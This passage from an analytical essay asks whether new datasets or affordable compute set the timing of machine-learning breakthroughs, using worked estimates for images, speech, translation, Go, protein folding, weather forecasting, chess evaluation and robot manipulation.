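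Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025) makes a more recent version of his argument. It links each of four advances to a new source of data: deep networks to ImageNet, transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to web text, chatbots to people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models to programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers. In support, it cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

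That experiment suggests that the choice of network can matter less than the data, but it doesn't test whether data matters more than compute. Most of these data sources also existed long before anyone could learn much from them. Compilers are decades older than reasoning models, and the web was already huge in 2005. Freethink expects Google to train models on YouTube's videos once models are efficient enough or computers are powerful enough. The videos already exist, so by this account the missing input is a more efficient model or a more powerful computer.

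Wissner-Gross's own prediction has a similar weakness. He wrote that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for human-level long-form writing and standardised exams within a few years. Language models later learned to pass many such exams, but they relied on transformers, which Google introduced in 2017, and on much larger training runs.

### What the CIFAR-10 study measured

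Souza and colleagues tried to measure the influence of open labelled datasets directly. The published version of their study, from 2025, draws on seven interviews, a survey with 295 responses and a statistical analysis of 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. They compared papers that mention CIFAR-10 in the title, abstract or keywords with papers that mention other datasets, to see which group later papers and patents cited more often.

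Their model estimates the expected number of citations as

exp(βC + other terms),

where C is 1 if a paper mentions CIFAR-10 alone and 0 otherwise. The other terms allow for differences such as the number of authors, links to companies, the subject and the year. For patents, β is 0.418, and exp(0.418) is 1.52, so these papers received 52% more patent citations than similar papers without CIFAR-10.

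The difference was larger at first. Among papers from 2010 to 2014, those that used only CIFAR-10 had about twice as many patent citations and 64% more scientific citations. For later papers, the advantage in patent citations fell to 44%, with weaker statistical support, and the advantage in scientific citations disappeared. In a model with a separate term for ImageNet, papers that used it received 47% more scientific citations over the whole period than papers that used other datasets.

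These results show which datasets appeared in influential papers, but not whether the datasets made the papers influential. Good research groups may have chosen CIFAR-10 early, for example. Every paper in the sample mentions some dataset, so the study can't estimate what would have happened without one. It also leaves out the 23 most-cited papers, on the grounds that breakthroughs aren't comparable with ordinary work. That is sensible for estimating an average, but Wissner-Gross wanted to explain breakthroughs.

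The survey is weaker evidence. About three-quarters of respondents considered CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for deep learning, but the researchers had sent it to authors whose papers mentioned the CIFAR datasets. Five of the seven interviewees had links to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the funding body the dataset is named after. Souza and colleagues also acknowledge funding from the institute.

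The interviews do explain why a small dataset mattered. Rob Fergus, who helped to organise the labelling, said that researchers developing a method need to run experiments quickly. ImageNet was too big for that, but they could try ideas on CIFAR-10 and then move to something harder. He doubted that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10. Souza and colleagues argue that open datasets let neural networks realise their potential once computing power was no longer a major problem. But CIFAR-10 was useful largely because it needed little computing, which suggests that computing power was still limiting what researchers could try.

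### Twenty-year-old recordings

Speech recognition separates the effects of data and compute better than image recognition does, because the recordings were about twenty years old when neural networks overtook earlier methods. Texas Instruments recorded Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, in 1990 and 1991. Researchers used it for years to train recognisers based on hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures.

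Such a recogniser cuts speech into short frames, usually 100 per second, and describes each with a few dozen numbers. People designed the procedure that produces these numbers, and they chose to discard most of the sound. The hidden Markov model then treats each speech sound as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At each frame, the model either stays in the same state or moves to the next one, with learned probabilities, so one chain can fit both slow and fast speech. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has to infer them from the sound.

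A Gaussian mixture estimates how well a frame fits a state. For a frame x and a state s, it computes

p(x | s) = Σₘ wₛₘ N(x; μₛₘ, σ²ₛₘ),

where each N is a bell-shaped curve with its own centre μ and spread σ², and the weights w add up to 1. Several curves are necessary because different people pronounce the same sound differently. The recogniser combines these values with a language model and searches for the most probable sequence of words.

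Sounds change with their neighbours, so good systems use separate states for the same vowel in different words. The Switchboard system had 9,304 states, each with 40 curves. A curve needs 39 centres, 39 spreads and one weight, which gives

9,304 × 40 × 79 ≈ 29.4 million parameters.

Training fitted these to transcribed speech, so the older method also learned from data, as in translation. Neural networks at first replaced only the Gaussian mixtures.

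Researchers had tried to replace the mixtures with neural networks around 1990. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, write that networks with one hidden layer had some success, but not enough to seriously challenge the mixtures. They attribute the lack of deeper networks to both the hardware and the learning algorithms of the time. One group, at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, built its own parallel computer, the Ring Array Processor, to train its networks.

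The crossover on a public test came two decades later. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained a deep network on about 300 hours of Switchboard. The network reduced the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The table adds Hinton and colleagues' intermediate results for the same test.

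| Model for matching frames to states | Hours of training speech | Parameters | Word error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with five extra frames on each side | 309 | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with better labels and most weights removed | 309 | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
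| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

The last two rows show that the older method could match the network, but only with more than six times as much speech and several passes over each recording. More data could partly make up for a weaker model, but the network outperformed the older method without a new, larger collection of recordings.

The third row suggests that researchers around 1990 already had a suitable kind of network, one with a single hidden layer. A network of this kind beat the mixtures when it was large enough and received neighbouring frames as input. But it had to choose among 9,304 states, whereas the early networks used much coarser categories. With only 180 states, three for each of 60 sounds, it would have about 2.8 million parameters instead of 45 million. The finer categories were a new idea for neural networks, and they made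 training take about 16 times as much computation.

### How much computing speech needed

The deep network's training compute can be estimated in the same way as AlexNet's. At 100 frames per second, 309 hours of speech contain 111 million frames. Assuming ten passes through the data, about as many as Google used for a network that transcribed YouTube videos, training took

6 × 45.1 × 10⁶ × 111 × 10⁶ × 10 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

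or about two-thirds as much as AlexNet. One of AlexNet's graphics cards, working as efficiently as it did for Krizhevsky, would have needed about a week.

In 1992, when the Switchboard recordings already existed, Moravec's desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. At one operation per instruction, it would have needed nearly 500 years to train this network. At the 500 MIPS that Moravec reported for AI programs in 1998, training would still have taken 19 years. A smaller network would have trained faster, and the Berkeley computer was faster than a workstation, but neither would have closed a gap this large.

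Buying more ordinary computers did not help much either. Hinton and colleagues explain that Gaussian mixtures are easy to train on many machines at once, whereas their networks learned from small batches of examples in sequence. A GPU made training ten to a hundred times faster by dividing up the arithmetic within each batch. The first network of this kind to succeed with a large vocabulary learned from just 24 hours of spoken searches on mobile phones. Its developers trained it in about four days on one GPU and estimated that an ordinary processor would need three months. The network transcribed 69.6% of test sentences correctly, compared with 63.8% for a strong mixture system.

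That result is further evidence that data was not the bottleneck. The networks also beat mixture systems when trained on 50 hours of broadcast news and on 5,870 hours of voice input to Google's services, but the improvement did not grow steadily with the amount of speech. Google's network made 23% fewer word errors than the best mixture system, compared with a 33% reduction for the network trained on 309 hours of Switchboard.

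Algorithms had also improved. Hinton's group had developed pre-training, in which each layer learns patterns in the sound before the network is trained on labels. This helped revive interest in deep networks, but on Switchboard it reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. Choosing the starting weights carefully turned out to give much of the same benefit. These methods, and the finer categories, help explain why speech recognition did not change as soon as GPUs became easy to program in 2007. Researchers first showed that deep networks worked on a small phone-recognition test in 2009, then on the mobile searches, and only then on Switchboard.

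Running a trained network was a smaller obstacle. At first, a processor took 1.6 seconds to recognise one second of speech, which was too slow for a live service. Storing the weights less precisely and using faster instructions reduced this to 0.21 seconds without loss of accuracy. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) reports that the error reduction on Switchboard had passed 40%.

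### Four fields compared

The table below compares speech with images, translation and Go for a group with $10,000 to spend on graphics cards. It assumes that a card cost at most $1,000 in the year of the winning run and that prices halve every 2.46 years. For images and speech, the price was low enough before 2007, so the table uses 2007, the year CUDA was released. The lag starts when the later of the two inputs, data or compute, became available.

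| Field | Enough data | Compute affordable | Crossover | Lag | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 2010 | 2007 | autumn 2012 | about 2 years | 264 for one network |
| Speech | early 1990s | 2007 | 2011 | about 4 years | about 170 (estimate) |
| Translation | 2005 | end of 2013 | October 2014 | under 1 year | 15,400–21,500 |
| Go | by 2007 | 2021 | October 2015 | about −6 years | 34,800 |

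Data was the last input to become affordable in only one of the four fields, images. In the other three, it was available years before a small group could pay for the computing. The gap between the data becoming available and machine learning overtaking hand-built methods was about 2 years for images, 20 for speech, 9 for translation and at least 8 for Go, or nearly 10 on average. That is more than three times the average in Wissner-Gross's Edge essay. These four are also famous successes, so they can't replace a control group, but they show that a new dataset does not always come just before a breakthrough.

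The lags are less certain than they look in the table because they depend on the assumed budget. If a speech group had $1,000 to spend instead of $10,000, it could not have bought the equivalent of a 2011 card until 2011, and the lag would shrink from four years to almost nothing. For Go, using Google's budget instead of the small group's changes the lag from negative to about eight years.

GPU-hours are an even rougher way to compare fields, because the cards came from different generations. AlexNet's training run did about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per GPU-hour, while one of Sutskever and colleagues' translation networks, trained two years later on eight GPUs at once, did only about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

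## Does the rule hold for proteins, weather, chess and robots?

Learned methods have had famous successes with images, speech, translation and Go, and four more fields give the rule a wider test. Learned methods have also overtaken hand-built ones at predicting protein shapes, forecasting the weather and judging chess positions. But the robots that do useful work handling objects still rely heavily on hand-built methods.

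The estimates below assume that a chip-hour costs $2, the middle of the range used for Go, and that prices halve every 2.46 years. They cover two budgets, the small group's $10,000 and the $100,000 that a well-funded laboratory might spend.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested such predictions on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, some entrants modelled each protein on related ones with known shapes, while others worked from physics and chemistry. Accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and entrants still could not accurately predict the shapes of difficult proteins.

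DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018 with AlphaFold, which relied mainly on a convolutional network. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score as 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. In 2020 DeepMind entered a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its total as 244.0, compared with 92.1 for the next group. The scoring differed between the two contests, but the lead had clearly grown. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error for the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

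The final training run was fairly cheap. It took about a week on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs, plus four days of further training. Each chip has two cores, so the run used

64 × 24 × 11 ≈ 16,900 chip-hours,

or $34,000 at the assumed price. That is half as many chip-hours as AlphaGo needed, though the chips were faster. The contest entry cost more, because DeepMind trained one network to predict shapes for about 356,000 unsolved proteins, then trained new networks on a mixture of real structures and its most confident predictions. The entry used five networks. If each took a full run, the total comes to about $200,000. The paper has 34 authors, and one year of work from each, at the $100,000 a year that Moravec assumed, would have cost $3.4 million.

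The data cost far more than any of this. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes determined by experiment. Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins solved this way at around 100,000. If each took one scientist half a year, the archive represents about $5 billion of work, which DeepMind got for free. AlphaFold 2 also needed lists of related proteins from other organisms, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 relatives to compare. Cheap genetic sequencing had supplied billions of protein sequences by 2018, without anyone working out the proteins' shapes.

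It is hard to say when these data became sufficient, because both collections grew steadily. DeepMind used structures published up to April 2018, so that is the latest possible date. A budget of $100,000 would have covered one training run by 2016, so the lag was about two years measured from the data or four measured from the compute. The same budget would not have covered all six runs until early 2023, and $10,000 would not have covered even one until late 2024.

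DeepMind had plenty of money in 2018, and two years of falling prices would have less than doubled the computing it could buy. So the improvement between its two entries must have come largely from the design of the network.

AlphaFold 2 keeps two tables. The first lists the sequences of the protein and its relatives, aligned by position. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so this table holds clues about which positions are close together. The second stores what the network has inferred about every pair of positions. Earlier networks passed information from the sequences to the pairs only once, whereas AlphaFold 2 passes it in both directions in each of 48 successive blocks.

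The pairs have to be consistent with one another. For any three positions i, j and k, the distances must satisfy

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k),

since otherwise no three-dimensional shape could fit them. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates its entry for i and k using the entries for i and j and for j and k. Its last stage treats the amino acids as loose pieces, and turns and shifts each one until they form a structure. The network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process several times.

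Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy. They argue that building in this much geometry let the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. Since another $5 billion of experiments was not an option, the design may have mattered more than the price of chips. The design also spread quickly. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (July 2021) describes another group's network, which used related ideas and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

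### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has a much stronger engineered method than the other fields had. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid and use supercomputers to solve its governing equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a model of this kind called HRES, which meteorologists generally consider the most accurate for single forecasts. Faster computers improve it, but it cannot learn directly from records of past weather, so experts have to improve the equations and approximations themselves.

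*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presented a learned alternative from Google. The model takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction to make the next one. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one TPU. The network passes information between 40,962 points around the globe through both short and long links, and the long ones let distant regions affect each other within a few layers.

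Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5, ECMWF's archive of past weather. Each state in the training set has 227 values at about a million places, and 39 years at four states a day make roughly 57,000 states, or 1.3 × 10¹³ numbers in all. Training took about four weeks on 32 fourth-generation TPUs:

32 × 24 × 28 ≈ 21,500 chip-hours,

or $43,000.

GraphCast's errors were smaller than HRES's on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. GraphCast did significantly better on 99.7% of the targets below the two highest levels. It also predicted tropical cyclone tracks more accurately between 18 hours and almost five days ahead, but HRES was better at predicting extreme heat 12 hours ahead.

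Part of this advantage could come from scoring forecasts by squared error, which favors blurred forecasts. If a storm might hit either of two places, forecasting half a storm in both gives a smaller expected squared error than betting on one. GraphCast learned to blur its forecasts in this way, but the equations behind HRES do not produce this blurring. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave each the best score, and GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the targets. They left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall figures have known biases.

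ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) dates the launch of ERA5 to 2016. A laboratory with $100,000 could have afforded the training run by the end of 2019, about three years before GraphCast. That lag assumes chips cost $2 an hour. It would be five and a half years at $1 an hour and one and a half at $3. A group with $10,000 would not be able to afford the run until 2028, five years after GraphCast.

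The data were free, but they depended on the method that GraphCast was meant to beat. Nobody measures the temperature and wind at a million places and dozens of heights every six hours. ECMWF fills the gaps by running its physics model forward a few hours and adjusting the result to fit observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. It made ERA5 by applying the 2016 version of this procedure to decades of past observations. Daryl Kleist of NOAA, the American weather agency, told Jacobs (*NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*) that learned models owe much of their gain in skill to training on such data.

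GraphCast therefore needed a good physics model as well as chips and observations. People had spent decades improving that model, and this work does not get cheaper when chip prices fall. Because GraphCast depended on that model, it also replaced hand-built methods less fully than machine learning did in other fields. Lam and colleagues wrote that no one should regard their method as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

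ECMWF has since run both kinds of model side by side. It tested its learned model, AIFS, four times a day from October 2023, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and made it operational in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. That July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) claimed similar gains for this version, though it runs at a lower resolution than the physics-based equivalent. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that the first learned models tended to produce forecasts that were too smooth.

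In 2026 ECMWF was still improving both its physics model and its learned model, AIFS. Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026) describes an upgrade that improved how the physics model handles sudden heavy rain and added waves and snow cover to AIFS's forecasts. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. But according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, operational learned models still rely on the traditional procedure for working out the current state of the atmosphere. In November, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described a real-time trial of a learned system that forecasts directly from observations. If it works well enough, producing each forecast will no longer require input from the physics model.

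### Chess evaluation

In 2017, AlphaZero showed that a learned program could win at chess, but it used thousands of TPUs. In 2020, a much cheaper method overtook the hand-written formula in Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program. This method ran on ordinary processors and could have been affordable years earlier.

A conventional chess program looks many moves ahead and scores each resulting position. The scoring has to be fast, because a slower formula lets the program examine fewer positions. Stockfish's formula combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand, and developers tuned it by playing huge numbers of test games.

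The replacement came from shogi, or Japanese chess, where the leading programs already learned their scores. They added up weights for the positions of three pieces at a time, a method proposed in 2003 that spread after the source code of the program Bonanza appeared in 2009. The sum is fast to update after a move, but it can't easily represent that a piece is useful in one situation and useless in another. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) described NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that could represent this and was just as fast.

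Most of NNUE's 32 million weights are in its first layer. Each input is either 1 or 0 and stands for one piece on one square, together with the position of the player's own king. The layer's output is the sum of the columns of weights, W, for all inputs that equal 1. When a move turns position p into position q, the program can take the old sum v(p) and change only what moved:

v(q) = v(p) − Σ W(removed inputs) + Σ W(added inputs).

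Each column has 256 numbers, and the program keeps one sum for each player. A simple move removes one input and adds another, so updating both sums takes about 1,000 additions. The later layers have only 17,440 weights in total. Nasu used 8-bit whole numbers for them, which let one processor instruction handle many multiplications at once.

He gave no results for playing strength, but Stockfish's developers tested their version thoroughly. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that the network had joined the program's code on 6 August 2020. The gains below are in Elo points, the standard measure of chess strength. Counting a draw as half a win, a player with a 93-point lead is expected to score about 63%, and one with a 250-point lead about 81%.

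| Comparison | Gain from the network |
| --- | --- |
| 60,000 fast games on one processor thread | 93 points |
| 40,000 slower games on eight threads | 89 points |
| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11, September 2020 | about 130 points |
| Network over the hand-written formula in later versions | about 250 points |

The third figure, from Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, includes the effect of other improvements to the program. The last figure comes from Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The developers deleted the hand-written formula in August 2023.

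The network learned from positions that a chess program had scored by searching a moderate number of moves ahead. At first, that program presumably used the hand-written formula, so the hand-built method helped produce the training data for its replacement, as in weather forecasting. The network could outplay the formula because it learned to judge immediately what a program using the formula could find only by searching.

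These data were cheap. Stockfish's announcement mentions only "millions of positions". Whittington (2023), in *Games for Training NNUE?*, a post by a developer of chess programs, gives a time of about 20 milliseconds per position. At that speed, scoring 100 million positions takes a four-core desktop computer about six days. Training is cheap as well. A position uses about 37,000 of the weights in Nasu's network, so ten passes through 100 million positions would take

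6 × 37,000 × 10⁸ × 10 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP,

or a two-thousandth as much as AlexNet. A 500-MIPS computer of the kind that Moravec described in 1998 could have done it in about five days. Scoring the positions would have taken longer. If a modern processor core runs 20 times as fast, ten such computers would have needed between six and seven weeks.

Later networks used far more data. According to the instructions for *nnue-pytorch*, Stockfish's training program, the best ones were trained on 16 billion positions. Whittington estimated that 120 processor cores could produce two to three billion positions a week, so 16 billion would take five to eight weeks. At an assumed three cents per core-hour, they would cost $3,000 to $5,000. For the training itself, nnue-pytorch's *Hardware requirements* (2022) recommends a single gaming GPU. A small group could therefore afford even the improved version,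 and the first version to win needed much less.

Running the network was probably harder than training it. In 1998 an ordinary PC processor could do only about four of the 17,440 multiplications at a time, which would probably have slowed the search considerably. Instructions that handle 16 at a time date from 2006, and the version Nasu used, which handles 32, reached Intel's processors in 2013. Measured from those two dates, the lag in chess was between 7 and 14 years.

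Neither hardware nor a complete lack of interest in learning can explain that delay. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) had already described a general method for learning evaluation formulas that work with this kind of search. Nasu writes that after AlphaGo, shogi programmers tried large convolutional networks, which needed GPUs and still fell short of the top programs unless they had special hardware like AlphaZero's. The programmers lacked a network designed around the search and the processor they already had. An estimate of the cost of a learned chess program based on AlphaZero in 2017 would have been far too high.

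### Robot manipulation

Robots that handle objects depend on data that mostly does not exist yet. A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but a robot needs video paired with the exact commands its motors received. The roboticist Ken Goldberg compares these two kinds of data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025).

Goldberg estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a network that handles both. As a rough check, reading ten trillion words at 200 words a minute, day and night, would take 95,000 years. The largest set of robot data that he knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many robots and people had collected in less than a year. At one year of data per year, collecting a set as large as the vision-language model's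 would take 100,000 years.

People collect this kind of data by teleoperation: they steer a robot by remote control through a task, such as folding a towel, again and again. If the operators earn $20 an hour, 100,000 years of recordings would cost

100,000 × 8,766 × $20 ≈ $17.5 billion

in wages alone. That is almost two million times the small group's budget. Falling chip prices would not help, because nearly all of the cost is labour. To finish in ten years, about 44,000 people would have to steer robots full time.

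Goldberg's estimate assumes that the rate of collection stays constant. Supporters of teleoperation have good reason to doubt that, because many companies were already building robot fleets and hiring operators when he wrote. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would still take 17 years to pass 100,000 years of data, and someone would have to fund the collection.

Simulation could avoid the problem, since a simulated robot needs no operator and produces its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. The data would then get cheaper along with computing. Goldberg agrees that this works for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips, but he thinks it fails for handling objects, where success depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a robot trained in a realistic-looking simulation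 can still learn the wrong movements.

Video is plentiful by comparison. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. Even if all of it were useful, it would cover only about a third of the gap. It also lacks motor commands, and he does not expect computers to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future.

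The 100,000-year figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. In translation, better settings reduced the text that a network needed by a factor of at least 150, and a 150-fold reduction here would cut the requirement to about 670 years. A robot might also need less data if it started from a vision-language model that already recognises towels and cups. But the requirement could also be higher, because an hour of towel-folding is far more repetitive than an hour of reading.

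The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those who expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years, through an approach similar to the one that worked for chatbots. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* is more cautious but also warns against assuming that progress will be slow, because computer vision seemed just as hard until deep learning produced a sudden breakthrough around 2012. This comparison supports Goldberg's opponents less than it seems to, because the web was already full of photographs before 2012 and labelling them took a few years, whereas most of the raw data for training robots is missing.

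Goldberg proposes putting robots to work with hand-built methods and letting them collect data as they go. Engineers know how to calculate the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point, for example, or plan a path around obstacles. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, combines such methods with learning in machines that sort parcels. Over four years, these machines recorded 22 years of data from more than 100 million parcels. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but going by these figures, working robots seem to collect data faster than the teleoperation projects he describes. The total is still far below 100,000 years, and sorting parcels is only a small part of what a general-purpose robot would have to learn.

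### Short lags, long lags and no crossover yet

The table measures lags in the same way as the one for the first four fields. For proteins, it counts one training run.

| Field | Enough data | Compute affordable at $100,000 | Crossover | Lag | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proteins | by 2018 | 2016 | 2020 | about 2 years | short |
| Weather | 2016 | end of 2019 | December 2022 | about 3 years | short |
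| Chess evaluation | before 2006 | 2006–2013, to run the network | August 2020 | 7–14 years | long |
| Robot manipulation | not by 2025 | unknown | none | none | threshold not reached |

On a budget of only $10,000, the lags for proteins and weather become about −4 and −5 years, because Google's teams won before a small group could have paid for the training. The result for chess hardly changes, because the network was affordable on either budget. Chess is therefore the strongest evidence in these four fields against the timing claim. Hobbyists had access to the hardware and data, and many skilled people were competing to write the best program, but the crossover still took at least seven years.

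Robotics provides no evidence yet for or against the timing claim, but it is a better test of the forecasting claim than proteins, weather or chess. Goldberg stated a data requirement and a collection rate before any crossover had happened, and both could turn out to be wrong. If a general-purpose robot beat hand-built systems after training on 100 years of data, that would show his requirement was a thousand times too high.

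## Could more money or better algorithms have brought the change forward?

In principle, someone with about $5 billion could have trained a network as large as GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, on the graphics cards of 2012. Epoch AI calculated this by simulating very large training runs on the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet. In the simulation, the largest possible three-month run used 10²⁶ FLOP and 16 million cards at about $300 each. The chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4 cost about $400 million, so if the two runs were the same size, waiting a decade cut the bill about twelvefold.

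### Sixteen million graphics cards

The main technical difficulty is communication, because the cards must exchange results at every step. In the simulation, the eight cards in one machine share data at 8 gigabytes a second, but data moves between machines at only 1 gigabyte a second. The best plan trains 1,024 copies of the network on different data, splits each copy's layers into 32 successive stages, and divides the arithmetic of each stage among 512 cards. That takes 1,024 × 32 × 512, or 16.8 million cards.

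At their peak speed, 16 million cards would do

16 × 10⁶ × 1.58 × 10¹² × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in three months, so the plan needs them to run at about half speed. Krizhevsky got 31% from two. Epoch AI's researchers also had to guess some of the inputs, including how long a message takes to travel between cards and what share of its peak speed a card can sustain.

The $5 billion covers only the cards. At 250 watts each, 16 million cards would draw 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Three months of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour would cost another $430 million. Ordering that many cards would probably also have raised their price.

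Even then, the buyer would not have got GPT-4. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. By that rule, at six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, had about 9 billion tokens. The web of 2012 held far more text than that, but someone would have had to collect and clean it.

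The buyer would also have lacked the transformer. The obvious design in 2012 was the LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 better methods had made training about 3,360 times more efficient than it was with an LSTM. By that estimate, the $5 billion run would have achieved about as much as 3 × 10²² FLOP did in 2023. It is also hard to see who would have paid for 16 million graphics cards in 2012, when most vision researchers still doubted networks that trained on two.

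Later training runs grew mostly because people became willing to spend more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 million times as much as AlexNet used. If prices halved every 2.46 years, a dollar bought about 40 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2012. Larger budgets account for the rest, a factor of about five million.

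### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms also bring the date forward. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each one used before it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

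| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in computation per pass | Total reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times (an increase) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

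The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If training had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer networks' training steps shrank over time, which often doubled or quadrupled the measured gain.

The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations. In a contest called DawnBench, entrants cut the price of training a more accurate classifier from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. At that accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in operations. Much of the drop in price therefore came from better chips, cheaper rental and programs that used the chips more fully.

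Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the nine-month halving time for image recognition by fitting a statistical model to about a hundred networks instead of retraining them. They attribute about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Epoch AI explains that such results depend on the target, because an old network given more compute soon reaches an easy target but might never reach a hard one.

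The uncertainty is even larger for language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If K is 1,000, better software alone would close the gap in three years at the tenfold rate, ten years at the twofold rate, and less than two years at the fiftyfold rate.

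Algorithms also improve less regularly than averages like these suggest. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes a study of 113 families of conventional algorithms, such as sorting methods. On large problems, 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, but in large and infrequent steps. Algorithmic progress is therefore harder to extrapolate than chip prices, which change fairly smoothly, because one new algorithm can suddenly move the threshold by years.

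### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Suppose that an old method's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls with compute C as aC^(−α), and a new method's as bC^(−β). The new method can match the old one with C/f(C), where

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the new method saves the same factor at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with compute.

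Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models and removing recent improvements one at a time. Most of the changes made since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

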